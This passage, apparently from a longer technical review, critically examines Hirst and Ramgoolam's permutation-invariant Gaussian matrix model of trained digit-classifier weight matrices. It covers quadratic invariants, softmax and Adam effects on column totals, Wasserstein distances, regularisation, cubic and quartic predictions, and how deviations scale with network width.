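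The four numbers in the last column agree closely in every row, as predicted. The five parameters that should be zero are not in the table, but none exceeds 0.014 in absolute value in any of the six ensembles. A covariance between two independent lists with variances $a$ and $b$ and nine free numbers each, measured over 1,000 runs, has a standard error of about $\sqrt{ab/9000}$, and similar formulas hold for the other parameters. Of the 30 fitted values, 28 lie within two standard errors of zero, which is about what chance would give. The largest, $f_{10}$ in layer 3 with a Gaussian start, is 2.8 standard errors from zero.

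Hirst and Ramgoolam do not draw this conclusion from their tables. They take the large deviations as a reason to use the general 13-parameter model instead of the simple Gaussian. But the general model's extra freedom over the five-parameter one goes unused here.

Layer 3 fits the pattern too, even though its rows stand for fixed digits and only its columns can be relabelled freely. This is because the 13 invariants do not change when rows and columns are relabelled together. Combining these joint relabellings with free relabellings of the columns gives every pair of separate row and column relabellings, so the averages have to satisfy the same eight equations. The 13 averages therefore do not depend on which row belongs to which digit, even if the rows differ a lot.

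### Row totals, column totals and the average weight

Three changes account for nearly everything in the table. The entries became larger, their mean moved away from zero, and the row and column totals now vary less than they would if the entries were independent.

The mean entry, $f_1/10$, is about 0.04 in layer 1, 0.05 in layer 2 and −0.06 in layer 3. These means are small, at most about an eighth of the entries' standard deviation in the Gaussian-start networks, but far larger than chance would produce. Both initialisations lead to nearly the same values.

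For independent entries, $f_6$ and $f_9$ would equal the common value in the last column. In layers 1 and 2 they are clearly lower, and in layer 3 with a Gaussian start the row variance is only half the common value (0.14 against 0.27). Two entries in the same row of that layer must therefore have a slight negative correlation, about −0.045. This would be hard to detect from a single pair of positions, because a correlation estimated from 1,000 runs is only accurate to within about 0.03. But a row of ten entries contains 45 pairs, and together they cut the variance of its total by 40%. The invariants make such small correlations easier to detect by pooling all the pairs that the symmetry makes equivalent.

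This also rules out the two-way random-effects version of the five-parameter model, which cannot produce totals that vary so little.

The behaviour of the column totals in layer 3 has a likely explanation in the loss. The network turns its ten outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for an entry of the last matrix is

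$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = (p_i - y_i)\,h_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to digit $i$, $y_i$ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, and $h_j$ is the activity of hidden neuron $j$. (This assumes that the softmax acts directly on the output of the last matrix, as it normally does.) The $p_i$ add up to 1 and so do the $y_i$, so the ten gradients in a column add up to zero. Plain gradient descent would leave every column total exactly where it started, with $f_1$ at 0 and $f_6$ at 0.1.

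Adam rescales the gradient of each entry separately, so the upward and downward pushes on a column's weights no longer cancel. If a hidden neuron responds mainly to one digit, one weight in its column gets a strong push upwards and the other nine get weak pushes downwards. Adam makes the steps more nearly equal in size, so the nine downward steps outweigh the upward one and the column total falls. This would explain why the mean weight is negative in layer 3, though nobody seems to have checked. Retraining with plain gradient descent would show whether Adam is the cause.

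If so, some of the most conspicuous changes in layer 3 have no effect on what the network does. Adding the same number to all ten weights in a column shifts all ten outputs equally, which leaves the softmax result unchanged. The sevenfold growth of $I_{10}$, the square of the sum of all the weights, is entirely a change of this kind.

### How far the whole distribution moved

Thirteen separate deviations are awkward to compare, so Hirst and Ramgoolam also work out a single distance between two fitted models. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions comes from pairing draws from one with draws from the other. Its square is the smallest possible average squared distance within the pairs. For two normal distributions of a single number, with means $m, m'$ and standard deviations $s, s'$, this is $(m-m')^2 + (s-s')^2$. For Gaussians with many variables and covariance matrices $\Sigma$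 and $\Sigma'$, the second term becomes

$$\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma' - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma'\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

Splitting the matrix into blocks makes this easy to calculate, because the largest piece is only a 3 × 3 matrix. When the covariances between blocks of the same kind are negligible, as they are here, the squared distance reduces to

$$\mathfrak d^2 = (f_1-f_1')^2 + (f_2-f_2')^2 + \sum_k n_k\left(\sqrt{f_k}-\sqrt{f_k'}\right)^2.$$

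The sum runs over the seven variances, and $n_k$ counts the free numbers that share each one, from 1 for $f_3$ to 36 for $f_{13}$.

Hirst and Ramgoolam measured the distance from each start at every epoch. It grew smoothly, quickly at first and then more slowly. It was larger for later layers and, within each layer, larger for uniform starts. Putting the fitted parameters into the formula gives the squared distances after 50 epochs. The table also has the squared distance to the closest simple Gaussian, with whatever mean and variance fit best:

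| Start and layer | From the initial distribution | From the closest simple Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 1 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian, 2 | 1.7 | 0.06 |
| Gaussian, 3 | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| Uniform, 1 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| Uniform, 2 | 3.9 | 0.09 |
| Uniform, 3 | 6.6 | 0.20 |

When Hirst and Ramgoolam write that the simple Gaussian is a bad fit after training, they are comparing the trained weights with the simple Gaussian that described the initial weights. Refitting its mean and variance removes at least 95% of the squared distance in every row of the table. The remaining difference is small but real, as the row variances in layer 3 show.

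The same formula can compare the two initialisations. The squared distance between them is 1.8 before training, and after training it is 0.55 in layer 1, 0.39 in layer 2 and 0.80 in layer 3. Training for 50 epochs brought the ensembles closer together but did not erase the difference in the size of the initial weights. That difference also explains why the uniformly initialised networks move further during training, because they start with smaller weights than the other networks and end with weights of a fairly similar size.

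The distance uses only the 13 parameters, so, like the fit, it is insensitive to the shape of the distribution. For the uniform initialization, Hirst and Ramgoolam measure the distance from a Gaussian with the same variance.

### A penalty on large weights

Hirst and Ramgoolam trained another 1,000 networks from the Gaussian start with L2 regularisation, which adds 0.01 times the sum of squared weights to the loss. Average accuracy was 90.7%, up from 89.1% without regularisation. They call this marginally better, but the difference is about six standard errors. The standard deviation between runs fell from about 7 percentage points to 3.5, so there were probably fewer bad runs.

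Without the penalty, the deviations mostly grew throughout training, whereas with it many invariants moved far from their starting values early on and then came back part of the way. $I_3$ is the clearest example because the penalty for each matrix is 0.01 times $I_3$. With the penalty, the deviations also became similar in size across the three layers.

The Wasserstein distances follow much the same pattern. With the penalty, the later layers stayed closer to their initial distributions than they did without it. Early in training the earlier layers had moved furthest, the reverse of the unpenalised runs, but the order later switched back. Layer 1 moved away from its initial distribution and then partly returned.

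The weights can return to nearly their initial size without the network losing what it learned. The strength of the penalty determines their final size, but they can still be arranged very differently from how they started. Other invariants stayed far from their initial values. The largest deviations were now in $I_{10}$ in layers 1 and 2 and in $I_8$, the squared column totals, in layer 3.

The softmax argument predicts the result for layer 3. Where the penalised loss is at a minimum, the gradients in each column must add up to zero. The contributions from the data already cancel, which leaves

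$$0.02\sum_i W_{ij} = 0.$$

Every column total must therefore be zero, regardless of how well the network classifies digits. $I_8$ should fall from 10 to nearly zero, a drop of about 95 times the published standard error. The column variance $f_6$ should also fall to nearly zero, which puts the last layer at the edge of the 13-parameter family, because the density exists only when all the variances are positive.

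## Cubic and quartic averages: where the Gaussian model fails

The 13-parameter model matches the linear and quadratic averages however the weights are distributed, because those averages set its parameters. Its predictions for products of three or four entries can be wrong. Hirst and Ramgoolam compared 39 of these predictions with trained weights, and in 10 × 10 matrices all 39 were close. The predictions for the sums of $W_{ij}^3$ and $W_{ij}^4$ were less accurate when a penalty kept the weights small, and much less accurate in wider networks. Some of the width effect probably comes from how Hirst and Ramgoolam measured the difference between the predictions and the trained weights.

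### How a Gaussian predicts higher averages

The means and covariances of a Gaussian determine all its other averages. The rule for calculating them is Wick's theorem. For four jointly Gaussian numbers with mean zero, one splits the product into pairs in every possible way and adds up the results:

$$\langle wxyz\rangle = \langle wx\rangle\langle yz\rangle + \langle wy\rangle\langle xz\rangle + \langle wz\rangle\langle xy\rangle,$$

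where the angle brackets stand for averages. If the means are not zero, each factor can either join a pair, which contributes a covariance, or stand alone and contribute its mean. A product of three factors then has four terms and a product of four has ten. When all the factors are the same entry, with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the terms combine into

$$\langle W^3\rangle = m^3 + 3ms^2, \qquad \langle W^4\rangle = m^4 + 6m^2s^2 + 3s^4.$$

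In layer 3 of the digit networks with a Gaussian start, the mean entry after training is −0.063 and the mean square is 0.266, so the variance is 0.262. (The diagonal entries have almost the same values as the others.) For the hundred entries together, the model predicts

$$\sum W_{ij}^3 \approx 100\,(-0.0003 - 0.0495) \approx -5, \qquad \sum W_{ij}^4 \approx 100\,(0.006 + 0.206) \approx 21.$$

The predicted sum of cubes, −5, is negative only because the mean is negative. If the entries were also skewed, the measured sum would differ from −5, and if they had heavy tails, the sum of fourth powers would exceed 21.

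The predicted average of a product of different entries also depends on their covariances. For example, the cube of the matrix's total $T$ is the sum of $W_{ij}W_{kl}W_{mn}$ over all six labels. In layer 3, $T$ has mean −6.3 and variance 31, so the predicted average of $T^3$ is $(-6.3)^3 + 3(-6.3)(31)$, or about −840.

### Which invariants they tested

Kartsaklis and colleagues counted 52 cubic and 296 quartic invariants. Hirst and Ramgoolam chose those whose graphs have very few nodes or nearly as many as possible:

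| Nodes in the graph | Cubic | Quartic | A cubic example: the sum of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $W_{ii}^3$ |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | $W_{ij}^3$ |
| One fewer than the maximum (5 or 7) | 4 | 4 | $W_{ij}W_{jk}W_{lm}$ |
| The maximum (6 or 8) | 1 | 1 | $W_{ij}W_{kl}W_{mn}$ |
| *Not tested* (3–4 or 3–6) | 37 | 272 | $W_{ij}W_{jk}W_{ki}$ |

At one end of this range, the sum of $W_{ij}^4$ depends on the shape of the distribution of single entries, whereas at the other end, $T^4$ depends only on the distribution of the total, which the central limit theorem makes nearly Gaussian whatever the entries look like. For example, the total of 100 independent uniform entries has an excess kurtosis of −0.012, compared with −1.2 for each entry. Good predictions for the invariants with the most nodes are therefore weak evidence that the weights are Gaussian.

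The omitted middle contains invariants that could reveal learned structure. One of them is

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} W_{ij}W_{kj}W_{kl}W_{il} = \sum_k \nu_k^4,$$

the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. Consider again a 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian matrix with a rank-one pattern of strength 3 spread evenly over its entries, and let the pattern take a new random position in every run. The sum of $W_{ij}^4$ would miss the model's prediction by about 0.02 standard deviations. The sum of $\nu_k^4$ would miss it by more than 10.

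In their study of currency markets, Barnes and colleagues tested all 31 cubic and quartic invariants of their symmetric matrices. The Gaussian model's four worst predictions were all for invariants whose graphs have three to five nodes and contain a closed loop of three or four edges. Its prediction for the sum of $\rho_{ij}\rho_{jk}\rho_{ki}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation matrix, was off by 2.04 standard deviations. Nobody knows whether weight matrices behave the same way, and most invariants of this kind have not been tested on them.

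If the rows and columns of a matrix can be relabelled separately, the average of a product depends only on which factors share a row and which share a column. A complete test would then need only 10 independent cubic averages and 33 quartic ones, instead of all 348. That is just four more than Hirst and Ramgoolam calculated, but their 39 overlap heavily under this symmetry. They do not determine, for example, the average of $\sum_i R_i^3$, where $R_i$ is the total of row $i$. This average would show whether the row totals are skewed, as they would be if a few neurons had unusually large positive totals.

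### Results for 10 × 10 matrices

For each invariant, Hirst and Ramgoolam calculated the deviation

$$\frac{|\text{predicted average} - \text{measured average}|}{\text{standard deviation of the invariant between runs}}.$$

This measure comes from the currency study. Its denominator is much larger than the standard error used as the denominator for the linear and quadratic invariants.

When the weights were initialized from a Gaussian, the deviations were close to zero before training, as expected. They rose during training and then fell, ending well below 1 for all 39 invariants. The sum of $W_{ij}^3$ fluctuated the most. Deviations were larger on average in later layers. In the last layer, this may be partly because rows that belong to different digits were pooled.

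With a uniform start, one invariant stood out before training, the sum of $W_{ij}^4$. Its deviation follows from the formulas for a uniform distribution on $\pm a$. The average fourth power of an entry is $a^4/5$, while a Gaussian with the same variance would give $3(a^2/3)^2 = a^4/3$. The standard deviation of the fourth power is $\tfrac{4}{15}a^4$. For $N^2$ independent entries, the deviation is therefore

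$$\frac{N^2\left(\tfrac13-\tfrac15\right)a^4}{N\cdot\tfrac{4}{15}a^4} = \frac N2,$$

or 5.0 for a 10 × 10 matrix. Hirst and Ramgoolam attribute the generally good fit at initialisation to the central limit theorem, since every invariant is a sum over many entries. That argument does not apply to this one. The central limit theorem makes the sum of 100 fourth powers roughly Gaussian, but centred on the true average of 0.20, and the model predicts 0.33.

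The deviation then dropped quickly, and after training it too was well below 1, so the weights had lost the flat shape of their initial distribution. This fits the explanation that a trained weight is mostly a sum of many small updates. If the change in each weight were Gaussian and independent of its starting value, the excess kurtosis in layer 1 would go from −1.2 to about −0.17, because the variance grew from 0.033 to 0.087. In layer 3, where the variance reached 0.19, it would go to about −0.04.

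To compare the start and end of training, Hirst and Ramgoolam also calculated a normalised change,

$$\frac{D_{\text{end}} - D_{\text{start}}}{D_{\text{end}} + D_{\text{start}}},$$

where $D$ is a deviation. It was mostly positive for Gaussian starts, where the model got worse, and mostly negative for uniform starts, where it got better. Quartic invariants with few nodes improved the most and cubic ones with few nodes did badly.

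Much of this follows from the starting distributions. Chance alone gives an untrained Gaussian network deviations of perhaps 0.02, so a rise to 0.1 gives a normalised change of 0.67 even though the final fit is still good. Uniform entries are symmetric, so their cubic predictions are already accurate before training and can hardly improve. Their quartic predictions start out poor, so almost any change improves them.

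### What a deviation below 1 rules out

Hirst and Ramgoolam conclude from the small deviations that the 13-parameter model describes trained weights well. How strong this evidence is depends on how large the deviation would be if the weights were not Gaussian. For the sum of $W_{ij}^4$ in matrices with independent entries, one can calculate it from the fourth and eighth moments. These values are not in their paper:

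| Distribution of the entries | Excess kurtosis | Deviation, 10 × 10 | Deviation, 640 × 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1.2 | 5.0 | 320 |
| Nearly Gaussian | 0.1 | 0.10 | 6.5 |
| Logistic | 1.2 | 0.46 | 30 |
| Laplace | 3 | 0.60 | 39 |

A 10 × 10 matrix of Laplace entries would have a deviation below 1, although its entries are not Gaussian. Heavy tails increase the gap between prediction and measurement, but they also increase the standard deviation of the fourth powers, which is in the denominator. For a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, this standard deviation is infinite, so the measured deviation would shrink towards zero as the number of runs grew. The measure is therefore very sensitive to flat distributions but rather insensitive to heavy-tailed ones, which are more common in trained networks.

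As with the currency data, a small deviation can still be statistically significant. Over 1,000 runs, a deviation of 0.1 is about three standard errors of the measured average. For the sum of $W_{ij}^4$, it is closer to six because the prediction comes from the same runs. When the weights in those runs happen to be large, the predicted and measured values rise together, which cancels half of the chance error.

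For the currency data, 27 of Barnes and colleagues' 31 predictions were within one standard deviation of the measured average, but only 13 were within three standard errors. They consider the standard deviation better for judging whether the non-Gaussian part of the distribution is small, and the standard error better for judging whether it exists. Hirst and Ramgoolam give only the standard-deviation comparison for the digit networks, although both could be made.

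Dividing by the standard deviation that the fitted Gaussian predicts, rather than the measured one, fixes the problem with heavy tails. The Laplace matrix would then score 3.1 instead of 0.60. Barnes and colleagues also calculated these predicted standard deviations. For the sum of $\rho_{ij}\rho_{jk}\rho_{ki}$, the measured standard deviation was 9.4 times the predicted one, so the deviation of 2.04 becomes about 19.

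### Wider networks

To study width, Hirst and Ramgoolam trained networks with two hidden layers of equal size $N$, which leaves one square matrix to analyse. They ran 1,000 networks at each of four widths, all from a Gaussian start:

| Width | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.86% | 0.23 |
| 40 | 96.66% | 0.01 |
| 160 | 97.79% | 0.01 |
| 640 | 97.96% | 0.22 |

The deviations for the sums of $W_{ij}^3$ and $W_{ij}^4$ increased steeply with width, while several others stayed low at every width. Hirst and Ramgoolam conclude that the model fits wide networks less well and breaks down for these two sums.

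But these deviations would grow even if the distribution of the entries stayed exactly the same. With independent entries, the gap between prediction and measurement is proportional to the number of entries, $N^2$, and the standard deviation of the sum is proportional to $N$. For a nearly Gaussian distribution with excess kurtosis $\kappa$ and skewness $\gamma$, the deviations are approximately

$$\frac{N|\kappa|}{\sqrt{96}} \quad\text{for } \sum W_{ij}^4, \qquad \frac{N|\gamma|}{\sqrt{15}} \quad\text{for } \sum W_{ij}^3.$$

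Increasing the width from 10 to 640 therefore multiplies both by 64. At width 640, an excess kurtosis of 0.015 is enough for a deviation of 1. $T^4$ behaves the opposite way, because adding more entries makes the total more Gaussian.

The growth is slower if the non-Gaussian shape comes from differences between neurons or between runs. Suppose every entry is Gaussian, but half of the entries have a variance 32% above the average and half have a variance 32% below it. The pooled histogram has a kurtosis of 3.3 whichever way the variances are distributed. The deviation of the sum of $W_{ij}^4$, however, depends strongly on what shares a variance:

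| What shares a variance | N = 10 | N = 40 | N = 160 | N = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each entry has its own | 0.24 | 0.95 | 3.8 | 15 |
| All incoming weights of a neuron | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| All entries of a run | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the last row, each matrix is drawn from a simple Gaussian, but the variance differs between runs, so the ensemble is not a simple Gaussian. A more extreme example has variance 0.1 in half of the runs and 0.3 in the other half. The pooled variance is 0.2, so for a 10 × 10 matrix the model predicts a sum of $100 \times 3 \times 0.2^2 = 12$, but the actual average is $100 \times 3 \times (0.1^2 + 0.3^2)/2 = 15$. Such differences in variance matter for the digit networks because some of the runs at width 10 evidently went badly, and their weights may well have a different size.

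Differences in scale between runs cannot explain a large deviation, though. Let $u$ be the variance of the entries in one run and $u'$ the variance in another, and let the means be zero. The gap is $3N^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$ and the standard deviation between runs is at least $3N^2$ times that of $u^2$. Since $u$ and $u'$ are positive,

$$\mathrm{Var}(u) = \tfrac12\langle (u-u')^2\rangle \le \tfrac12\langle |u^2-u'^2|\rangle \le \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\mathrm{sd}(u^2).$$

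The deviation of the sum of $W_{ij}^4$ is therefore never above 0.71, at any width. Anything larger has to come from within the matrices.

The accuracies at width 640 also suggest a few failed runs. With 1,000 networks, a standard error of 0.22 points means a standard deviation of 7 points between runs, compared with about 0.3 points at widths 40 and 160. Six networks that did no better than guessing would produce that spread. If their weights were very large, they would mainly increase the denominator and make the deviation from the Gaussian model smaller.

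The change with width could also be real, because the size of a training step relative to the weights grew with width. Adam takes steps of roughly the learning rate, which was 0.01 for every network. The initial weights have standard deviation $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.32 at width 10 and 0.04 at width 640, so one step is about 3% of a typical initial weight in the narrowest network and 25% in the widest. The weights of the wide networks moved away from their Gaussian initial values much faster, and at the larger widths they were still changing after 50 epochs. Repeating the experiment with a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ would separate the effect of width from that of relative step size.

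The same caution applies to the linear and quadratic invariants, whose deviations also grew with width. The standard error of $\sum W_{ij}^2$ at the start of training is 0.045 for every $N$, but the sum averages $N$. If training raises the mean square by 10%, the deviation is 22 standard errors at width 10 and 1,400 at width 640. At widths 160 and 640, $T^2$ replaced $\sum W_{ij}^2$ as the invariant with the largest deviation. Hirst and Ramgoolam infer that products of different entries become more important in wide networks. But if the mean entry is a fixed fraction of the standard deviation, the deviation of $T^2$ grows as $N^2$ and that of $\sum W_{ij}^2$ grows as $N$, so $T^2$ must eventually have the larger deviation.

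They also found that the Wasserstein distance from the starting distribution grew roughly as a power of the width. Increasing every weight by the same percentage would also produce a power law, since the squared distance would then be proportional to $N$.

Comparing the skewness and kurtosis of the entries at the four widths would show how much of the trend is real, because neither grows automatically with the size of the matrix. Both follow from the averages of the sums of $W_{ij}$, $W_{ij}^2$, $W_{ij}^3$ and $W_{ij}^4$, which Hirst and Ramgoolam have already calculated. Their code is public, and they offer the weights, about a terabyte, on request.

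### A penalty that makes the fit worse

The deviations in the 10 × 10 matrices became slightly larger with L2 regularisation. Hirst and Ramgoolam had expected the penalty to improve the Gaussian model's fit by pushing redundant weights to zero, leaving fewer weights to describe. Most deviations were still well below 1, but those of the sums of $W_{ij}^3$ and $W_{ij}^4$ rose considerably, and some exceeded 1. Width cannot explain the increase, because the matrices are the same size with and without the penalty.

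They suggest that the penalty breaks the permutation symmetry the model relies on. This cannot be right, because the penalty is a multiple of $\sum W_{ij}^2$, which is one of the 13 invariants and so stays the same when neurons change places. The penalty does break the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, since doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged but generally changes the penalty.

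Pushing redundant weights to zero is a more likely explanation, since it makes a distribution less Gaussian. Suppose the penalty switches off three of the ten neurons in each of two neighbouring layers. Only 7 × 7 = 49 of the 100 entries between these layers are then different from zero. If the 49 are Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the pooled variance is $0.49s^2$, and the model predicts

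$$\sum W_{ij}^4 = 100 \times 3 \times (0.49s^2)^2 = 72s^4.$$

The actual average is $49 \times 3s^4 = 147s^4$. The standard deviation between runs is $69s^4$, so the deviation is 1.1. If the remaining weights also have a mean of half their standard deviation, the deviations of the sums of $W_{ij}^3$ and $W_{ij}^4$ are both about 1.1, because a cluster at zero beside a mostly positive group skews the histogram.

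It is unknown whether any neurons switched off. Counting the rows and columns whose entries are all tiny would answer this, and would describe the weights better than any cubic or quartic average. Any neurons that did switch off would resemble the nearly idle ones that Ding found in the early blocks of Qwen models.

### Adding cubic and quartic terms

Hirst and Ramgoolam propose to correct the model by adding the invariants it predicts badly. The logarithm of a Gaussian density contains only linear and quadratic terms, to which they would add small multiples of $\sum W_{ij}^3$ and $\sum W_{ij}^4$. This would add two parameters, compared with 348 for a general model up to fourth order.

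The preprint by Barnes and colleagues works through the case of a single variable with the density

$$p(x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\lambda}{24}x^4\right).$$

For small $\lambda$ one can replace $e^{-\lambda x^4/24}$ by $1 - \lambda x^4/24$. The even moments of a Gaussian are $\sigma^2$, $3\sigma^4$, $15\sigma^6$ and $105\sigma^8$, so

$$\langle x^4\rangle \approx \frac{3\sigma^4 - \tfrac{105}{24}\lambda\sigma^8}{1 - \tfrac{3}{24}\lambda\sigma^4} \approx 3\sigma^4 - 4\lambda\sigma^8.$$

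The standard deviation of $x^4$ is about $\sqrt{96}\,\sigma^4$. Dividing the difference of $4\lambda\sigma^8$ by it gives $0.41\lambda\sigma^4$, so the deviation is small when the correction term is small. Barnes and colleagues give this reason for dividing by the standard deviation.

Their example keeps $\sigma$ fixed, however, whereas the actual test fits the variance to the data. The extra term reduces the variance too, to

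$$\langle x^2\rangle \approx \sigma^2 - \tfrac12\lambda\sigma^6.$$

A Gaussian with this variance predicts a fourth moment of $3\sigma^4 - 3\lambda\sigma^8$. This leaves a gap of $\lambda\sigma^8$, a quarter of the original, and the deviation falls to $0.10\lambda\sigma^4$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the variance is 0.995 and the fourth moment is 2.96, compared with predictions of 3 from the original Gaussian and 2.97 from the refitted one. A given deviation therefore implies a correction term four times as large as one would infer from the published example.

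The refitted calculation also gives an excess kurtosis of approximately $-\lambda\sigma^4$, so one can measure the kurtosis and solve for $\lambda$.

For heavy tails, this rule gives a negative $\lambda$. The fourth-power term in the exponent is then positive and outweighs the quadratic term for large $x$, so the density grows without limit and cannot be a probability distribution. A cubic term by itself has the same problem in one direction, whatever its sign. The first-order formulas still work for small corrections, but they don't correspond to an actual distribution from which one could draw new weights. Adding a sixth-power term of the right sign would fix this but require another parameter. A Student-t or a mixture of Gaussians would be simpler in many cases.

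The choice of quartic term also matters, because a multiple of $\sum W_{ij}^4$ changes the shape of each entry's distribution separately. If the entries were Gaussian but some neurons had larger weights than others, the right correction would instead use the sum of $W_{ij}^2W_{ik}^2$, which is large when large entries share a row. This sum's graph has three nodes, so it is among the invariants that Hirst and Ramgoolam did not test.

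Nobody seems to have fitted such an extended model yet. Barnes and colleagues expect small cubic and quartic terms to improve their predictions significantly, but left the calculation for later because it is more intricate than the Gaussian one. Ramgoolam's July 2026 review uses the same deviation measure and adds no new results on neural networks. It lists models of rectangular matrices with separate relabellings of rows and columns as an extension still to be developed, in this case for particle-collider data.

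The results on neural networks come from one study of square matrices in small fully connected networks that classify digits, but most weight matrices in practice are rectangular. Hirst and Ramgoolam's code can already train on CIFAR's colour photographs, but they lacked the computing power to include them. They leave the question open for convolutional networks and transformers.
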